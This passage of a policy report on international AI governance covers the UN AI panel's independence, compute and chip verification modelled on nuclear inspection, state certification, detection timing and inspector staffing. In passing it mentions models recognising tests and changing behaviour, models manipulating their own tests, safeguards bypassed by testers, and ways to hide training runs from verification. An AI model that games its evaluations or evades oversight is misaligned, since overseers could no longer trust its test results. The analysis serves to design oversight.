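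The EU (2025) sets a stricter rule for its own AI panel, whose experts should be independent of every AI provider. This makes sense because their warnings can lead to enforcement. If the UN Panel banned company employees, it would lose some first-hand knowledge of how developers build and test models. Before the Panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise that would bar anyone with direct ties to industry or government from the main committee but allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. Company scientists would still explain their work, but other people would write the conclusions.

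The Panel's donors are a further concern. The Panel thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from technology. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the Panel gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests, but stress that this is not evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the Panel assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN's general defence is that members must disclose their interests and that its secretariat doesn't direct their scientific work.

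Such links don't prove that anyone altered a finding, and the Panel's brief on OpenAI, published four days before Ahmed's article, was critical. Funders or employers could more easily influence which subjects the Panel takes up than what it finds, and outsiders would struggle to detect that influence. Even unfounded suspicion can do damage. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which guides studies by the world's science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

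Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. They want the UN Panel to publish its declarations and to have a committee that can make members step aside. Publication could deter some good candidates, but secrecy would probably harm the Panel more, because so much of the field's expertise and money comes from a few companies.

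One person's roles can also overlap. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, notes that Bengio chairs the Safety Report and leads a project that receives money from a programme whose advisory board he joined. In 2025 the British government also announced a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, which he founded. Kahl argues that each role may have proper rules while nobody checks the combination. A conflicts committee could check it by reviewing all of a person's roles together.

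### Procedures and priorities

Resolution 79/325 doesn't explain how the Panel should select evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements. In the climate and biodiversity panels, all member states meet to decide such rules. The AI experts had to write their own rules while preparing their first report. They published the report as a "broad consensus" that no expert had to endorse in full, so a reader can't tell whether 25 experts or all 40 supported a particular finding.

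Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel's consensus approach smooths over disagreements it has a duty to record. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the Panel, defends the approach as deliberate caution. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the experts for agreeing on so much so quickly. Consensus makes a warning harder to dismiss, but it tends to exclude early evidence of a new danger, which governments most need from a fast-moving panel. The Panel could keep its consensus findings and print minority views beside them.

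McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects that the report warns about the power of a few companies while favouring a rapid spread of AI that would depend on them. A country could build its own data centres and still need Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models.

The Panel did warn that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over them, and its mandate prevents it from recommending the reforms that McNeil wants. But it didn't apply that limit consistently. It wrote that "proactive investment is needed" to include more languages and cultures, and that a global AI fund might help. If the Panel can discuss ways to spread AI, it can also describe the likely effects of breaking up concentrated ownership, or of a country adopting AI more slowly. Tucker and colleagues make a different complaint, that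 the Panel focuses on frontier AI and catastrophic risk at the expense of everyday harms. Readers could judge both complaints better if the Panel published an explanation of how its members chose their topics.

### Tests for an outsider

The Panel's hardest test is getting access to unpublished company data. It found that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, and the resolution gives the Panel no right to ask for more. Its September brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. The Panel could publish the data requests it makes to each company and the replies. If every important finding still rested on material that a company had chosen to release, the Panel would only be summarising what the industry says about itself.

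Delay is easier to measure. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July. The Panel's brief appeared on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks later. That is fast for an international body, although the Panel released the text unedited. For annual reports, an outsider could work out the typical age of the evidence behind each main finding. If that evidence were a year old, the leading systems could be finishing software tasks three to eight times as long as when it was gathered.

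Open disagreement would be a healthy sign. If each of the panel's 40 members independently had a 5% chance of rejecting any disputed finding, all of them would accept one such finding only 13% of the time, and two in a row less than 2% of the time. Members who talk to each other are not independent, but a panel that reported no dissent for several years would probably be hiding it.

Outsiders should also be able to look up who employs each member, what each donor gave and who stepped aside from which discussion. The Panel could add forecasts with dates, such as when AI agents will be able to finish a week-long software task, and later publish how accurate the forecasts were. A record of accurate forecasts would give sceptical governments a reason to trust the Panel's less certain warnings.

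Finally, governments have to use the Panel's work. Citations in speeches are weak evidence of this, because politicians quote whatever supports them. It would mean more if a government changed a testing rule or a budget and gave one of the Panel's findings as the reason, especially if the finding was unwelcome to its own companies. The hardest case is the United States, which voted against appointing the Panel's members and is home to most of the companies whose data they need.

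## Setting standards, checking compliance and answering breaches

Governments can accept all of a scientific panel's findings without acting on them. To change how companies build AI, they have to write a rule, require developers to declare what they are doing, check those declarations, decide whether anyone has broken the rule, and respond if someone has.

In September 2026 Norway's prime minister and Finland's president called for an institution that could set standards and "enable verification", and more than 20 leaders endorsed the idea, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China didn't sign but accepts oversight within the UN. President Trump promised to oppose any "globalist scheme of control". Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that more than 30 countries had backed the declaration by November.

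Supporters of global AI governance still have to decide who would check compliance. International inspectors could visit data centres and laboratories, as they visit nuclear plants. Alternatively, an international body could judge whether each state supervises its own companies properly, which is roughly how international oversight of aviation, shipping and banking works.

### Writing a rule that someone can check

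An inspector cannot measure compliance with a duty to "develop AI responsibly". Computing power is the easiest quantity to put in a rule. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggested that states license any model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion) and any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A data centre with 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would take about a month to reach the training limit, because each chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training.

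An operation count is only an indirect measure of danger, and it goes out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, that limit would have to fall to about 10²³ within four years to keep catching equally capable models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, stress that checking compliance with a technical rule is a separate task from showing that the rule reduces the danger.

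Tests of finished models come closer to what governments care about. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that American law require tests by government agencies or licensed organisations and let a regulator block a dangerous model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a rule would work only as well as the tests do. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the company releases the same model they tested.

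Rules about the pace of research are harder still. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants Washington and Beijing to agree in advance on warning signs and on which work should pause when they appear. Her signs include an unusual rise in chip use, which inspectors can measure, and increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own tests, which experts could argue about for months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores checks on research and acknowledges that publishing them could help those trying to evade them.

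### How nuclear inspection works

Under a standard agreement with the IAEA, a state declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors then audit the records. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 109 kg, either a kilogram is missing or a measurement is wrong.

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 0.1% could hide the loss of that much. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, some of which send data straight to headquarters. The agency bases its deadlines for detecting diversion partly on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect diversion within three months for plutonium in spent fuel and within a year for natural uranium.

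Accurate records of declared nuclear material don't reveal plants that a state runs in secret, as Iraq did before 1991. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which states report on imports, research and uranium mining, and let inspectors into more places. It was in force in 142 states by March 2024. But it is optional, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

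Inspectors only report to the board, whose member states decide whether a country has broken its agreement and can refer it to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. The process can take years. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in August 2002. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and referred it to the Council in February 2006. The first UN sanctions came in December 2006, 52 months after the plant became public.

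### What inspectors could check in AI

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that declared computing work is what the operator says it is and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared work.

Chips suit this kind of accounting because inspectors can count them exactly, which they can't do with plutonium. Production is also concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make their high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore argues that a regime could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and halt production as a last resort.

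Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the buildings housing only 15% of them. Epoch was looking for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. But if just 1% of the total stayed hidden, that would be about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 sites with 10,000 each. Chips are also smuggled. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

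Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site just under that size could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month. Training the largest models takes far more computation, but the amount needed to train a model that poses any given danger keeps falling. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a state could split a large training run among several ordinary-looking data centres, or disguise it as the routine use of a finished model.

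*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours directed by a remote auditor as a relatively established but relatively invasive way to check known sites. A tour can show that the chips are there but not how they are being used. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature.

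| What needs checking | Method | How ready it was in 2025–26 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of new chips | Tracking from the factory | Feasible if a few companies and their governments agree | Misses chips already sold |
| Location of known chips | Registers, video inspection | Video is relatively established | Intrusive |
| Hidden data centres | Satellites, power records | Reliable above about 10 megawatts | Small or scattered sites |
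| Use of a data centre | Billing records, software that recognises training | Usable where the operator cooperates | Little testing against deliberate evasion |
| Details of a training run | Meters on chips, network taps, cryptographic proofs | Mostly research | Years from wide use |
| Abilities of a finished model | Tests by outside evaluators | In use | The model may recognise the test |
| Any of these | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Available now | Depends on people talking |

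Inspectors could also compare a data centre's available computing time with the time used by its declared jobs. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs account for 6.6 million, the other 0.6 million may be idle time and repairs, or a hidden training run of about 9 × 10²³ operations. Power meters could help inspectors tell the difference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the site. The operator could later show that its declared jobs match the fingerprints.

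Meters built into the chips would give better evidence but take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. If work began in January 2027, the meters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari argues that it would be enough for tampering to leave a visible trace, as it does with the seals used in nuclear plants, and that governments shouldn't wait for equipment that nobody can break into.

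Software that recognises AI training from power and network use has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. Even at that accuracy, it would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are hidden training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of each group. It flags 95 of the hidden runs and 495 innocent jobs, so only about one alarm in six is real. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone considers penalties.

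The methods that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each independently had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, all six would catch 88% of violations, and the last three alone would catch 66%. In practice they would catch fewer, because a state that can frighten its engineers into silence defeats both whistleblowing and interviews.

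### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked much the same in its canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can't yet examine the inside of a model and produce evidence of its dangers that experts everywhere would accept.

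The IAEA also mostly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit its inspectors only by choice. An agreement against racing to build advanced AI would have to start with the leading states, which have the most to hide. Trager and colleagues note that the IAEA is easier to govern because the nuclear powers share an interest in keeping others from getting the bomb. The leading AI states have no such shared interest in regulation.

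Inspecting AI laboratories could also expose their secrets. A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to build a warhead, but an AI inspector who sees how a laboratory trains its models may learn something that would save a rival months of work. Chatham House argues that China can't accept outside access to confidential training processes or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home.

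### Certifying states instead of companies

In aviation, shipping and finance, international bodies assess governments and leave companies to national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits whether a state has proper aviation laws, licenses its crews and supervises its airlines. It can't ground a plane, but the American regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards. ICAO also organises help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. In shipping, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that neglect international standards.

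The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, assesses whether a country has the right laws and whether they achieve 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting money launderers. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a grey list while they fix them, and the worst cases go on a black list. FATF does not issue fines itself, but its members make their banks check transactions with blacklisted countries more closely. A bank that mishandles a risky client could face a fine of billions and lose its access to dollars, so many banks avoid these countries altogether. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

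Trager and colleagues propose applying this system to AI through an International AI Organization. It would certify a state if the state's laws met minimum standards and its regulators could enforce them. Members could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and refuse to export advanced chips to them. Certification could also require members to impose these restrictions. Countries usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate, so members could avoid punishing a violator only by acting together. However, the arrangement could collapse if one or two large markets left. States too small to run their own AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them.

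In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) proposed a version that would be quicker to set up. Governments would found a standards body through a declaration at a summit, as the G7 founded FATF in 1989 with one short paragraph. Trager thinks this would take months. The standards could forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside testing, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision. The body would not send inspectors to companies but could collect data from cloud providers and from developers that agreed to share it. Countries that control parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could withhold what they supply from states that failed to meet the standards.

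FATF's history supports parts of this plan. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, although it has only 40 members. Wagman, a former head of FATF's risk group, makes a similar argument in Fortune (2026), preferring the comparison with finance because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide.

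Trager is right that anyone can look up whether a country has passed a law, but it is much harder to see whether its regulator applies that law to a powerful company. In global health, states assess their own readiness for epidemics, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 article on the new pandemic agreement, reports that critics routinely question these assessments because they are easy to manipulate. Aviation has had a similar problem, even in a country with a strong regulator. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX for the American regulator, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. China grounded it two days before the United States did. A frontier AI company may be even more important to its government than Boeing is.

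| | International inspection | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks companies? | International staff | National regulators |
| What does the international body judge? | Whether sites match their declarations | Whether the state's laws and supervision work |
| Who imposes penalties? | The Security Council or the other parties | Governments, through access to markets and chips |
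| Danger to trade secrets | High | Lower |
| Typical failure | Hidden sites, or a veto | A government shields its own companies |

Certification suits rules that governments want their companies to follow, such as safety tests and incident reports. It is poorly suited to an agreement between rivals not to race, because a government that decided to race would also control the regulator whose reports were meant to expose it. Each side of such an agreement needs evidence it can check for itself. Even for ordinary safety rules, a certifying body would struggle to fail the United States or China, since other countries depend on their AI. If it listed only small countries as non-compliant year after year, it would probably be too lenient with the large ones.

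### How soon a breach has to come to light

Repeating the race game can make restraint worthwhile even when it isn't in a single round, but only if the other players detect a breach in time. A simple model shows how quickly they must detect it.

Two states choose each month whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each receives a monthly payoff of R if both restrain and P if both race. A state that races while the other restrains receives T. As in the earlier example, R is 3, T is 5 and P is 1. A government values a payoff one month away at a fraction δ (delta) of the same payoff today. A breach stays hidden for k months, after which the other state also races, permanently.

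A state that keeps the agreement gets R every month, and the discounted total is R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T for k months and P from then on, which comes to [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.95, then δᵏ is 0.513 after 13 months and 0.488 after 14, so detection has to come within 13 months. If δ is 0.85, it has to come within four months. A δ of 0.85 could describe a government that sees a 15% chance each month that the contest will end, perhaps because somebody has gained a decisive lead.

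The relevant delay includes both the time needed to find evidence and the time the other side then takes to respond. A procedure as slow as the one for Iran, which took 52 months from discovery to sanctions, would fail under either value of δ.

Inspectors don't need to be certain of detecting a breach. If a breach has the same chance of being detected at the end of each month, that chance needs to be only about 5% when δ is 0.95 and about 18% when δ is 0.85.

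The detection limit depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 20 a month instead of 5, the limit at a δ of 0.95 would drop from 13 months to two, and at a δ of 0.85 even detection after one month would be too late. The model also keeps the payoffs constant, whereas a lead in AI may grow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. A secret project that ran for 13 months could close a gap of that size and leave the other side unable to respond effectively. Inspectors would therefore be safer aiming to detect breaches within four months, even if both governments seem patient.

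Another problem is that a single false accusation would permanently end the agreement under the model's rule. If the monitoring system had a 1% chance each month of wrongly accusing a compliant state, there would be a 45% chance of at least one false accusation within five years. The rule also assumes that the injured state will carry out its threat to race forever, although both sides would do better if they returned to restraint. A real agreement needs smaller penalties that its members can undo.

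### Which treaties have worked

There is some discouraging evidence on whether treaties change what states do. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) went through 24,096 records over ten years, as Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly didn't.

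A study of international treaties found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed able to improve the weaker ones. Poirier and Hoffman recommend them for that reason in their policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Trager and colleagues use the same study to argue for tying AI standards to trade.

That argument is reasonable but goes a bit beyond the evidence. Trade treaties may work because of what they cover, not only because they have penalties. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has its own reason to care whether the others comply and something to withdraw if they don't. Human-rights treaties involve no such exchange, and adding an import ban to a safety standard doesn't create one. It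 helps if members also gain something from belonging, such as customers who trust certified AI. The poor results for shipping treaties are another reason for caution, since shipping is one of the models for certification. The 224 evaluations also cover only a small part of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

### Judging a breach and responding

Proof that a state has broken an AI agreement will often be incomplete. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest following nuclear practice and treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. Inspectors who can't prove what happened in a data centre can still show that its operator refused to let them in.

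The agreement could also set deadlines. A state might have 14 days to explain an anomaly and another 14 to admit inspectors, after which a technical panel would have 30 days to publish its finding. These steps could take up to 58 days, so to stay within a four-month limit, inspectors would have to spot the anomaly in about two months and members would have to respond almost at once. Some of the response should therefore be automatic, such as a freeze on new chip deliveries that lasts until members vote to lift it. That way, a state under suspicion couldn't protect itself by delaying the vote.

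Penalties give inspectors more time. If sanctions cut an exposed cheater's monthly payoff by 2, from 1 to −1, the longest tolerable delay rises from 13 months to 21 when δ is 0.95, and from four months to six when it is 0.85. Rewards have the same effect in this model if every state that appears to comply receives 2 a month and loses it when exposed. Members have to fund rewards every month, while sanctions cost them nothing until they use them. But rewards also give states a reason to join, which sanctions on members can't do.

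**Market access** works against states that sell AI abroad. Suppose the safety standards cost a country's AI industry $2 billion a year and exclusion from members' markets would cost it $10 billion. The country gains by complying if breaking the rules carries more than a 20% chance of exclusion. If members bought so little that exclusion would cost only $1 billion, even certain exclusion wouldn't make compliance worthwhile. A certification scheme therefore needs some large markets from the start. It would also need to avoid the side effects of FATF's grey list, which cuts off honest businesses from banks as well as criminals. A poor country that failed for lack of trained regulators should get help before being listed.

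Restricting **chip access** can work faster, since AI companies constantly need new hardware. It works best against countries that have no chip industry and could otherwise buy chips freely. It is harder to use against China, which makes its own AI chips, though fewer and less efficient ones than Nvidia's. The United States also restricts which chips China can import, so threatening to withhold those it already blocks would add little pressure.

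For such a country, access would work better as a reward. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some blanket bans and bring in revenue for American companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues for using export controls to test methods that a wider agreement would need later. Gomes argues that cutting countries off without an alternative drives users to smuggled chips and unmonitored AI, and suggests subsidised access to monitored cloud services instead. Such access would be cheap for the leading states to provide and valuable to most others, but recipients would want a guarantee that the supplier couldn't cut it off over an unrelated dispute.

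The same worry applies to remote "kill switches" in chips, which several proposals include. A switch would make punishment nearly instant, but whoever controlled it could shut down another country's hospitals and banks as well as its laboratories. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. Even with that protection, few governments would run essential services on chips that foreigners could disable, and the states most worth deterring would have the strongest reason to make their own chips.

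## Finding the people, the computing power and the access

An alarm from a power meter is useless unless somebody can tell a hidden training run from a faulty cooling system. People with these skills are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. A regime would need at least seven kinds of expertise, and the mix would depend on its tasks.

| Expertise | Function | Typical work |
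|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Testing models | Designing tests and noticing when a model recognises them |
| Chips and data centres | Verification | Comparing chip counts and power use with declared work |
| Cybersecurity | Testing, protecting secrets | Measuring hacking ability; guarding model weights |
| Biology and chemistry | Testing for weapons risks | Judging whether an answer would really help an attacker |
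| Law | Certification, findings of breach | Checking that a national regulator has real powers |
| Diplomacy | Access, responses to breaches | Settling disputes over inspections before they escalate |
| Languages and regions | Testing, certification | Finding safeguards that fail outside English |

Certifying states would mostly require lawyers and auditors who can read a regulator's files in the original language, while inspecting data centres would mostly require engineers. A certifying body would still need some model evaluators, because people who have never tested a model will struggle to judge whether a national regulator tests models well.

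### Whether inspectors must match the people they inspect

A measurement of a model's abilities depends partly on the tester's skill, whereas weighing plutonium takes no skill in bomb design. A skilled team that writes good prompts, connects the model to the right software and lets it work for longer may get it to do something that a weaker team never sees. The weaker team then reports the same low score that a safe model would get.

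Suppose a model can plan a dangerous attack, but expert testers get it to do so in only 5% of attempts, and less skilled testers in 1%. After 50 independent attempts, the experts have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once, and the less skilled testers have a 39% chance. The less skilled testers would need about 255 attempts to reach 92%. Having the computing power to run more attempts can therefore make up for some lack of skill, but not if the testers never think of the approach that works.

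In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues more generally that oversight assumes overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee, and that this becomes less true as AI's abilities outgrow theirs. Disclosure would be enough to let any statistician assess a secret formula that helps judges decide sentences, but not to let overseers assess a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Rost compared six oversight arrangements but was the only person rating them, and accepts that so few cases can't show whether AI's abilities or weak institutions cause the strain on oversight.

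There is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from what was then Britain's science ministry, AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. The examiners didn't have to know more than the models, because they had the answers. Many hacking tests are also easy to mark, since the model either gets into the target computer or doesn't. The institute's testers also got around the safeguards of every system they tried, although the time needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

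A tester's skill matters most when a test finds nothing, because a failed attack proves little unless the tester was good. A successful attack proves that a model can be dangerous, whoever carried it out. Some tasks also lack a simple answer key. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way. A tester who checks only the booking will miss that mistake.

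Nuclear inspectors weigh material, but they also need analysts who understand weapons programmes to search for secret plants, so the difference from AI inspection is one of degree. An AI regime needs a core of evaluators as good as the companies' own, and a larger staff who can run established tests and check records. It could keep the core small by requiring developers to show that their models are safe, because finding a flaw in a safety argument usually takes fewer people than constructing one.

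### The national institutes

Governments already employ some of these people in their AI security institutes.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025; over 100 technical staff by 2026 | Less than a third of the UK total | 145, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in compliance |
| Money | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | €46.5 million at the start |
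| Pay | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 | Federal scales, up to about $200,000 | $55,000–$120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal powers since August 2026 |

Britain's institute is the best funded. Mint's *AI oversight* gives its yearly budget, and HM Treasury promises another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the new government moved it into the prime minister's office in July. The move should help the institute's warnings reach the top of government, but it also makes it easier to put political pressure on its findings.

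The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), shows how such pressure can work. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre has some of the best technical people in Washington, but no company or federal agency is legally required to listen to them. The Associated Press found that by November it had no permanent head and its officials were reporting informally to a White House office. The centre may get more money, and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a request for $28 million for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs closer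 to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The EU AI Office has stronger powers but too few people to use them fully. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Even if all of them joined the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI alone. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's Croatian news report *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

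Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's hiring problems to low pay, slow procedures and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. The office also faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. A global body that tried to balance 193 would find this much harder, so broad regional targets would be more practical than national quotas.

Outside the West, Singapore has one of the more active institutes. It grew out of a research centre that the government set up at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million. The institute led a joint exercise in which members of the international network tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker on average outside English. Another exercise tested AI agents for fraud, data leaks and hacking. When several institutes test the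 same model, they can find out how much its score depends on which team ran the test.

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, wants to link it to the UN Panel so that more countries influence what the institutes measure. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced on 30 November that Britain is offering its own institute's expertise to other countries. This may be the fastest help available to a country without evaluators, but that country would then depend on British priorities and on Britain's access to the companies.

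### What the jobs pay

The AI Security Institute adds a technical allowance to base pay so that it can offer more than normal civil service salaries, according to its August 2026 job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Someone on the top salary of £145,000 receives a base of £74,605, and the allowance makes up the rest. Transformer reports that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn packages worth $1 million or more, and that a few get hundreds of millions. The institute's top salary is about a fifth of $1 million.

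A regime that paid on the UN scale could compete with national institutes for staff, though not with the companies. The UN adds a cost-of-living adjustment to its base salaries, and most of its staff pay no national income tax. A mid-career specialist in New York or Geneva takes home roughly $150,000 a year. Someone on the British institute's top salary takes home about £89,000 ($120,000) after tax and national insurance but before pension contributions.

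An international body would need other ways to attract evaluators. Evaluators at a company mostly see that company's models, while those at an international body could compare unreleased models from several developers and publish the results. Faster hiring would also help, and it costs little. Transformer reports that some candidates for the EU AI Office took other jobs while waiting months for an answer.

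### Ways to recruit

| Route | Main advantage | Risk to independence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career staff | Experience and memory | Staff defend the institution's past judgements | Outside reviews, time for research |
| Fixed terms | Current skills | Inspectors go easy on a possible next employer | Paid cooling-off period |
| Secondment from governments | Quick and cheap | Staff serve, or spy for, their home state | The regime employs and pays them |
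| Secondment from companies | Knowledge of the newest methods | Leaks and leniency | Advice on methods only, with no access to rivals' secrets |
| Contracted evaluators | Extra capacity at short notice | They need repeat business from companies | The regime chooses and pays them |
| Shared training school | A larger and more diverse pool | The sponsor shapes what students learn | Several funders and an independent curriculum board |

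The IAEA normally appoints professional staff for fixed terms of three years, which it may extend by two. Rotation brings in new skills but loses experience. If a new inspector takes a year to become fully effective, a force of 100 on five-year terms has to hire 20 people a year and has about 80 who are fully effective. Seven-year terms would raise that to about 86, and three-year terms would lower it to about 67. But AI knowledge goes out of date quickly. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told the government that 12 months is equivalent to three generations of frontier models. Five-year terms with time set aside for research would be a reasonable compromise, along with a few permanent posts for people who remember how earlier inspections went.

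The IAEA pays inspectors from its regular budget rather than voluntary contributions, which limits how many it can employ, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. States can also refuse individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. An AI agreement could limit each state to a few refusals a year, so that a state could reject someone it suspected of spying but couldn't remove everyone who knew its data centres well.

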